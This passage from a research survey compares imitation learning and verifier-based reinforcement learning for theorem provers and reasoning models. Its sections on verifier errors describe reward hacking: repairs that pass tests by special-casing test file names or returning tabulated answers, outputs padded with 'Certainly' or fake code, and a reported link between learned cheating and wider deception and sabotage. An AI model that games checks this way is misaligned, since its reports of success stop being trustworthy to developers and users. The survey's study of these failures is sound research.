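| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | Accepted proofs from expert iteration, plus hundreds of examples with written reasoning | 256 theorems per step, 32 attempts each | PutnamBench: 49 of 658 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | Proofs and corrections from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then accepted proofs of new problems | About 67,000 inputs, one pass | PutnamBench: 86 of 644 |
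| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Synthetic examples of tool use, given to an earlier prover | Over 1,000 steps | PutnamBench: 88% |
| NanoProof | 258,000 human proof steps | 96,967 statements | MiniF2F: 50.8% |

Few of the demonstrations in the larger systems came directly from people. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained on proofs that models had written and Lean had accepted, and Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 84.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, while the far larger DeepSeek model scored 82.4%. Imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the one it imitates, but Goedel-Prover-V2 also had new problems, a different base model and its own reinforcement learning.

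A clean test would train the same prover with and without each training stage, but the closest substitutes are measurements taken along a single pipeline. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the model proved about 50% of the training problems after fine-tuning and nearly 90% after reinforcement learning. Its answers also shortened from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Accuracy on 200 test problems kept rising too, so the model didn't merely memorize its training set. But the training set excluded problems that the fine-tuned model couldn't prove or proved too easily, which probably made the gain larger than it would be on an ordinary mix of problems.

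Lin and colleagues compared Goedel-Prover-V2 at several points during reinforcement learning. Success on a single attempt kept rising, but success within 32 attempts levelled off when the model wrote proofs from scratch. To limit the loss of variety, they blend the trained model with an earlier one. When the model could revise a failed proof using Lean's error messages, success within 32 attempts also kept rising. They suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few good examples of corrections, which left more for the model to learn through reinforcement learning. *ExecCritic*'s results on software tests are consistent with this.

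DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can answer with or without written reasoning, and its reinforcement learning focused on the reasoning mode. With one attempt per problem, it solves 61.9% of the MiniF2F test problems with reasoning and 59.5% without. With 32 attempts, the scores are 82.4% and 73.8%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because answers with reasoning are also about nine times as long and the two modes were trained on different demonstrations.

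### Theorems the prover can't prove yet

Reinforcement learning for these provers uses problems that the fine-tuned model can sometimes solve. Ren and colleagues keep theorems that are hard for the model but that it can still prove. Lin and colleagues use theorems that it proves some of the time, but no more than 75%. *Seed-Prover* (2025), the predecessor of *Seed-Prover 1.5*, excludes theorems that the model proves more than a quarter of the time.

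Lean can check parts of a proof separately, which can help with theorems the model can't yet prove. *Seed-Prover* gives the example of $1+2=3$, where the model first proves two lemmas, $1+1=2$ and $1+(1+1)=3$, and then combines them. Suppose a hard theorem needs five lemmas and the model has a 20% chance of proving each one. Its chance of proving all five in one attempt is 1 in 3,125, but if it can save each success and work on the lemmas separately, it needs 25 attempts on average.

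Ren and colleagues used this method to create their demonstrations that included reasoning. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, planned a proof in ordinary language and wrote a Lean outline with `sorry` in place of the details. A prover with 7 billion parameters then filled the gaps. They kept theorems that this prover couldn't prove whole but could prove piece by piece, then joined the pieces and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They also used the pieces as easier training problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 similarly turns the unfinished goals of failed proofs into new problems.

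A proof outline still needs good lemmas, and passing Lean's check is only weak evidence that it has them. Lean would accept a useless outline whose only lemma restates the whole theorem, because the theorem follows from that lemma. *Seed-Prover 1.5* therefore requires at least three lemmas and uses language models to judge whether they are true and easier than the original theorem, so that part of the reward is not formally checked.

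*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdicts on individual tactics, which can show a model where a failed proof went wrong. But a model can apply a long series of valid tactics without getting closer to a proof.

### General models overtake specialized provers

In 2026, general models that use Lean as a tool replaced specially trained provers as the highest scorers. For example, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent with Lean tools added. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 within the exam time.

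Moalla and colleagues then tested how much specialized software a general model needs to prove theorems. Their program, h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, search Mathlib and see error messages. When a proof fails the final check, a model summarizes what it has learned, and the work continues from there. The program includes no instructions for planning the proof or dividing it into lemmas.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved | System |
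|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 672 | Aleph Prover, August 2026 |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 670 | h1 with GPT-5.5 |
| IMO 2026 | 6 | 6 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| FATE-X (algebra at or beyond the level of PhD exams) | 100 | 90 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| FC100-solved (research conjectures with known solutions) | 100 | 78 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| FormalQualBench (theorems at the level of PhD exams) | 23 | 14 | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol |

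Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 33% of FATE-X less than a year earlier. PutnamBench is now mainly a test of cost. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports an average of about $74 per solved problem, while h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 43 FATE-X problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model built for Lean.

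These results show that a verifier can be valuable without any further training. In one accepted attempt, the model went through 1,123 rounds of reflection. Lean's messages changed the text the model worked from, while its parameters stayed the same. The results don't show that training on verdicts has become unnecessary, because developers of general reasoning models also use outcome-based training, and h1 measures the finished models rather than their training methods.

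### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its writer intended. According to Lean's language reference, trusting any of Lean's checks requires that the statement have its intended meaning.

Small slips can change a statement completely. In ordinary arithmetic, $a-b+b=a$. For natural numbers in Lean, subtraction stops at zero, so $3-5$ is 0 and $3-5+5$ is 5. A careless translation of this identity is therefore false. A contradictory assumption has the opposite effect and makes any conclusion provable:

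```lean
theorem nonsense (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : 1 = 2 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this proof because no natural number is below zero. The theorem is true only because it never applies to anything. In outcome-based training, the model would get a full reward for noticing the contradiction in such a statement, just as a broken program can be rewarded for passing an incomplete test suite.

Experts make these mistakes too. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, and it found short disproofs of several statements. One was the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces that Grigori Perelman proved two decades ago, which h1 could disprove because the formal version lacked a hypothesis. A prover can expose a statement that is accidentally false this way, but one that is accidentally too easy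 is harder to notice because the prover succeeds in proving it.

Automatic translation adds many more errors. When Lin and colleagues tested two translators on 300 competition problems, their own produced 228 acceptable statements and an earlier one, Kimina's, produced 161. Lean checked the statements' grammar, but language models judged their meaning and can make mistakes, so even these counts may be wrong.

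Research mathematics is harder still because it often needs new definitions. *Turing Agent* (2026) stresses that someone has to compare these definitions with the source text. It describes a system, Theo, that tests a proposed definition by proving simple consequences of it. A definition of "prime number", for instance, should make 7 prime and 1 not prime. Such tests can catch a bad definition, but passing them doesn't prove that a definition matches the author's intention.

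The most prominent Lean-checked result of autumn 2026 raised the same issue. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof. The check could not settle whether the proof should be allowed to rely on an outside force acting on the fluid. According to Scientific American, the proof solves the prize problem as written, but many experts had not imagined such a force as part of the problem.

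The announcement is poor evidence about training methods. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the agents worked for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. The verifier's known role was therefore to confirm an argument the agents had already found. OpenAI calls the system an internal model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck would not say whether the system's training had involved user data, according to Scientific American. The program h1 settled eight of the 236 open problems it attempted from Formal Conjectures, but its makers are similarly limited in what they can explain because the model behind it, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to OpenAI.

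### Proofs that are hard to read

Lean accepts any correct proof, however obscure, so a mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. This can happen when a proof is very long. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a proof of one competition problem with 1,333 lines and 1,701 tactics, and the longest proof from h1 has 7,124 lines.

Developers can at least reward brevity, since a program can measure length and Lean can check that a shorter proof still works. NanoProof's reward favours proofs with fewer levels, and its clean-up program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. *LeanPolish* (2026) also uses verified supervision to compress Lean proofs.

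A short proof isn't always clear, however. A single call to an automatic procedure such as `omega` may be the shortest proof and explain nothing. A mathematician who writes for other people chooses which intermediate facts to name and where to divide the argument. Demonstrations record those choices, which are missing from a proof checker's yes-or-no verdict.

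## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers or misses what matters?

Test suites and programs that check final answers are weaker verifiers than Lean. They can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). A verifier can also judge the final answer correctly but miss something else the developer cares about, such as whether the reasoning is sound.

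### How a small error rate becomes a large one

Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, $b$ the probability that it rejects a correct one, and $p$ the model's success rate. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$q=\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

A verifier that works well on easy problems can reward mostly wrong answers on hard ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of the model's answers are correct, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts all 50 correct ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 28% of the rewarded answers are wrong. This share is only 2% if the model succeeds half of the time, but 80% if it succeeds 0.5% of the time.

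If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. A perfect verifier would reject all eight, so every advantage would be zero.

### When training favours the wrong answers

Training can also change the share $q$. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the exact condition under which it grows, assuming exact gradients and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer. The share grows when

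$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so wrong answers can help reinforce themselves.

The condition becomes simple if the model has a separate adjustable number for each possible text. If the correct texts all have the same probability as one another, and so do the accepted wrong texts, the share grows exactly when each accepted wrong text is more probable than each correct one.

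The earlier model with a 5% success rate might spread its correct answers over fifty different programs, each with a probability of 0.1%, while its accepted wrong answers are all the same program, with a probability of 1.9%. Its rejected answers are spread over a huge number of texts. By the time training has raised the acceptance rate to 90%, over 99% of accepted answers are wrong, and the success rate has fallen from 5% to 0.6%. If a single correct program had the whole 5%, training would have the opposite effect, and only about 0.4% of accepted answers would be wrong when the acceptance rate reached 90%.

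Having many correct answers hurts here because every reward for the wrong program strengthens the same text, while the rewards for correct programs are split among fifty different ones. The example exaggerates the problem, since a real network that learns one correct program usually becomes more likely to write similar ones. But a shortcut that works on many tasks has the same advantage over solutions that differ from task to task.

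The verifier's verdicts can't show which accepted answers are wrong. If a test suite accepts two programs that behave differently on an untested input, the training record, including the verdicts, is the same whichever program is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers in some cases.

When a verifier accepts wrong answers, more information about correctness can solve the problem. In one language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, until the researchers added a correction based on audits, which showed whether some of the accepted answers were correct.

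### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, but one gives the answer as 0.5 and the checker accepts only 1/2. The rejected correct answer gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training makes it less likely. This mistake is more likely when a question has many acceptable answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one error. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

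The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not of correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest collection. If 800 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that rejects 14% of those and all 200 wrong ones rejects 312 answers, of which 112, or 36%, are correct. Over 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected more correct answers from stronger models.

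False rejections also cause more groups of rollouts to give no training signal. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

Many of these errors have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and found that four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop at the end could be enough to get an answer rejected. The rewrites are artificial, so these rates don't show how often the checkers reject a real model's correct answers.

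Software tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the task description, and 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description, so a solution that works but names the function differently fails.

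OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hardest for models, so the 59.4% rate applies only to those. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

### Programs that pass without working

Test suites also accept wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether language models could write bad repairs that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a repair that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. One repair changed the program's behaviour only for the file names that appeared in the test.

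A repair that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, because a bug can have many good repairs. On inputs that the problem description mentions, the repairs differed from the reference on only 8.2% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. These rates also show what a model can find when it looks for weaknesses, which is more than it would find by accident.

Both kinds of error are also common in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem engineers identified most often was tests that check too little.

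Making tests stricter to catch wrong answers can also make them reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block bad repairs, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference repair.

Answer checkers in mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, but Xin found a clear exception. One set-up accepted any number within 0.01% of the correct one, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

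### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer measures success, without doing the intended task. Not every verifier error leads to it. Suppose the verifier makes random errors, rejecting correct answers with probability $b$ and accepting wrong ones with probability $a$. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, a correct answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference, $1-a-b$, is positive for any verifier that does better than chance, so training still favours correct answers.

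In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed during training, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that follow a pattern. They trained models to add and subtract decimals and planted mistakes in a perfect verifier. Rejecting answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Accepting every answer that contained a certain word did lasting damage:

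| Verifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of an otherwise normal calculation. When the word was "python", the model replaced the arithmetic with something that looked like computer code and made up the output. Both tricks earned full reward. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much reward it gained by doing so. The initial rate of false acceptance didn't predict the damage.

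Gaps in real tests can be harder to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, in which weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points from the accuracy after training with better tests. The share of false acceptances also didn't grow over 800 steps. One likely reason is that exploiting a gap in one task's tests often doesn't help with the next task.

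Language models can recognize more correct answers than fixed rules can, but a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules rejected, which raised the average mathematics score from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned a model of this kind to judge answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%. But the policy learned to exploit this more accurate judge, and the best score in that run was only 55.6.

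Verifier accuracy before training is thus a poor guide to how well training will go. Good scores after training can also mislead. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, but memorization may be part of it. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

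### A rising score and a worsening model

Developers often add rewards for qualities besides correctness, which gives the model more ways to earn reward without being correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that searched for information to answer factual questions. The model earned points for overlap with the correct answer and for using words from the retrieved text, and lost points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

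By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could earn points for good search habits even when its answer was wrong. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't prevent a later collapse. To address this, Verma multiplied the other four parts of the score by a number that is zero when the answer has no overlap with the correct one.

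The size of the drop is uncertain because two evaluations of a later version of the agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference slightly larger than the drop itself. The task wasn't mathematics or programming, but the same problem can arise whenever a developer combines a verifier's reward with a reward for style or brevity.

A model that learns to exploit a verifier may also misbehave in other situations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on its coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work elsewhere. Rajan, citing several papers, also warns that such cheating can spread to broader misbehaviour.

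Anthropic's researchers had given their model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how often ordinary training causes it. Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, which suggests that it depends partly on whether the model treats the exploits as forbidden.

### Right answers with weak reasoning

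Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't show whether the written reasoning led to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure two aspects of the connection between reasoning and answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures whether the model uses what it writes. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each token $k$, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it eventually gave. With $T$ tokens of reasoning,

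$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero. If its probability is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning makes sense without the question. A second model reads the reasoning with its final answer removed and tries to work out that answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases where its two answers agree. A low score shows that the reasoning is too vague to check, but a high score doesn't prove that it is valid.

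Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Outcome-based training lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. On puzzles where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did better by about 5 percentage points on average. Where at least one score was high, reasoning helped by 18 points. Low scores may therefore mean that the model can solve the puzzle without writing anything out, not that it reasons badly. Either way, the text would mislead a person who reads it to check the answer.

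A few demonstrations helped. For eight kinds of puzzle with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning by a stronger model, leaving out the final answers, and then used outcome-based training:

| Examples of expert reasoning | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
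| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved the reasoning, without demonstrations or a loss of accuracy, but it didn't reliably help the model solve puzzles it almost never solved before.

### Feedback on each step

An older remedy is to judge every step of a solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared this with feedback on final answers for grade-school mathematics. The two methods were similarly accurate on final answers, but feedback on steps led to fewer reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that a model trained on human judgments of individual steps was better at picking correct solutions to competition problems than one trained on final answers.

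Feedback on each step would catch the derivation of 1974 in which two errors cancel. But people have to label many steps, and they make mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human-labeled steps, are wrong.

A policy can also exploit a model that scores steps. In *Checking the Checkers*, a policy trained against such a scorer lost 43% of its reward gain when its solutions were reworded, so much of the gain came from wording. In another experiment, using a step scorer as the main reward lowered a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%. Using the scorer only for groups of solutions in which every final answer was wrong avoided the problem. The model could then learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, while a correct final answer still earned more than good-looking steps.

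### Does imitation avoid these problems?

Imitation learning gives a model no verifier to exploit during training, but the model copies whatever mistakes the demonstrations contain, including those made by experts. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that found defects in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

Other mistakes arise when an imperfect verifier helps select the demonstrations. Rajan examined repairs from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming agent. The developers had kept only repairs that passed the tests, but a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 it reviewed to be wrong. One of these repairs checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. In a second training set, the rate was 5.4%. No person checked these judgments, and a second model that reviewed the first set found a higher rate.

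SFT copies such errors but doesn't favour the ones that are easiest to produce. In the earlier example, 28% of accepted answers were wrong, so a learner that matched the accepted answers exactly would succeed about 72% of the time. Repeating the process with the same verifier wouldn't change that rate. In the calculation with fifty correct programs, outcome-based training instead lowered the success rate to 0.6%. Real fine-tuning doesn't match its data exactly, but its objective gives no extra reward for finding a new exploit.

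Imitation can also copy the look of reasoning. If experts often write "checking this result" before a correct answer, SFT makes the model more likely to write that phrase, whether or not it has learned to do the check. More encouragingly, Yu and colleagues found that their model's answers depended more on its written steps after fine-tuning and outcome-based training.

Exploits copied from demonstrations can become more harmful if outcome-based training follows. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which only 1.2% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Two of six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of outcome-based training, and their real performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. Removing demonstrations that failed a more reliable check prevented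 the inherited cheating.

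## Which method keeps more than one way of solving a problem?

A perfect verifier gives the same reward to a model that can produce five proofs of a theorem as to a model that can produce only one. Having more than one method matters when the model gets several attempts, or when the method it uses most fails. SFT and outcome-based training have different effects on how a model divides its probability among correct answers.

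### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model gives each possible answer $i$ an adjustable score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the expected reward is $J=\sum_j\pi_j r_j$. Raising $z_i$ slightly raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$, so

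$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_i\pi_j r_j=\pi_i\,(r_i-J).$$

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong one has probability 0.3. Then $J=0.7$, and the gradients for the three answers' scores are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the score of the more common one rises six times as fast.

The rarer answer even loses probability from the first step, because its score rises too slowly to keep its share of the total. Following the gradient in very small steps gives these probabilities:

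| Success rate | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% |

The rare correct answer disappears because of how training updates the policy. The objective doesn't require it to disappear, since any division of probability between the two correct answers maximizes $J$. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers to a question by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at six to one, or about 86% and 14% if the policy always answered correctly.

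In SFT, the corresponding push on each score is $q_i-\pi_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of demonstrations that show answer $i$. If the demonstrator gives the two correct answers equally often, the pushes are −0.1, +0.4 and −0.3, so the rare answer gains the most. The pushes reach zero when the model's frequencies equal the demonstrator's. SFT therefore keeps the variety in the demonstrations and removes correct answers the demonstrator never gives.

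Most training sets have only one demonstration per question, which makes $q_i$ equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. Joshi and colleagues note that maximum likelihood over a flexible enough model class reproduces the answer frequencies in the data for each training question. With one demonstration, the model therefore becomes completely certain of that answer, even if the demonstrator chose the method at random. A network that can't memorize individual questions has to spread its probability over the methods demonstrated on similar ones. Repeated passes over the data make memorizing easier, and the model may then be overconfident on new questions too.

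Expert iteration can also reduce variety. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, cite an experiment by Dang and others in which pass@k fell during expert iteration. Averaging the model's parameters with those of an early version reduced the decline.

### Does outcome-based training add anything new?

If outcome-based training only shifts probability toward answers the model already favours, it should improve results when the model gets one attempt at a problem and worsen them when it gets many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was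 about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

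The model became more than four times as likely to solve a training problem in one attempt, but it could solve slightly fewer of these problems within 256 attempts (pass@256). On MATH500, pass@256 rose and then fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the starting model solved. Lucky guesses could inflate a starting model's score over many attempts, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Making the trained model's sampling more random only partly closed its gap with the starting model over many attempts.

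By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. Demonstrations can teach the student methods it would never have sampled, including the rare ones that Hou and colleagues found useful.

Whether an ability is new is a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can already solve it in principle, but raising that rate to 10% gives the user an ability that the starting model lacked in practice. In the programming experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe*, a model eventually solved nearly all of a set of tasks it had always failed before, which is hard to explain as training only raising the odds of solutions it could already produce.

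Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the total number of solvable problems falls but dispute what this means. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and tracked test problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance probably explains part of the gain, since 256 failures don't prove that a success rate is zero. But when the researchers updated the model only on training problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

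Another reply is that the models hadn't trained for long enough. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) attributes this view to the developers of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, longer training on the same problems didn't help. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Yang tested ProRL, it also did slightly worse than its starting model at 128 attempts.

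Earlier training may matter more. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), outcome-based training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. After SFT on the same questions, it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper hypothesizes that SFT had already shown the model the solutions, leaving it less to discover. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since many of the reported losses appear only with more attempts.

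### A small loss from a few problems

By late 2026, it was in doubt whether the starting model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows, at a point called a crossover. Yang argues that showing a crossover requires statistical evidence that, on the same problems, the trained model does better with few attempts and worse with many. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard. It passed narrowly, and it no longer passed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence of crossovers.

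A crossover that fails the test may still be real. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would have confirmed ProRL's crossover only 14% of the time. Verma reports a crossover for a 14-billion-parameter model from an experiment that cost about three dollars. The model's pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

Length limits can also hide a crossover. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of room in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%, and no crossover appeared. At 32,000 tokens, the starting model did overtake. Yang then tested four trained models at this higher limit on 1,060 competition problems:

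| Trained model | Change with 1 attempt (points) | Change with 128 attempts (points) | Crossover confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The larger models might still fall behind with more attempts. In Yang's own training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four versions of GRPO fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. SFT from the same starting model stayed ahead throughout.

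The whole loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, on which the trained model's success rate fell to zero. There was no general decline on hard problems, and many that the starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts became two to seven times easier. Results differed sharply even between two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never.

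Yang attributes such differences to how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training on other problems sharpens the model everywhere, so that on a new question each answer's probability is squared and then rescaled. If the correct answer starts at 10% and ninety wrong answers have 1% each, sharpening raises the correct answer to 53%. If a single wrong answer has the other 90% instead, the correct answer drops to 1.2%. In the real models, the lost problems usually ended in one repeated wrong answer, often the starting model's own most common mistake.

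Outcome-based training can therefore enable a model to solve some new problems while making it unable to solve others, and the net loss in the best tests is small. Pass@k can't show whether the model has learned a new way to reason. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examines the model's internals instead and concludes that training changes its output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

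### Rare proofs in Lean

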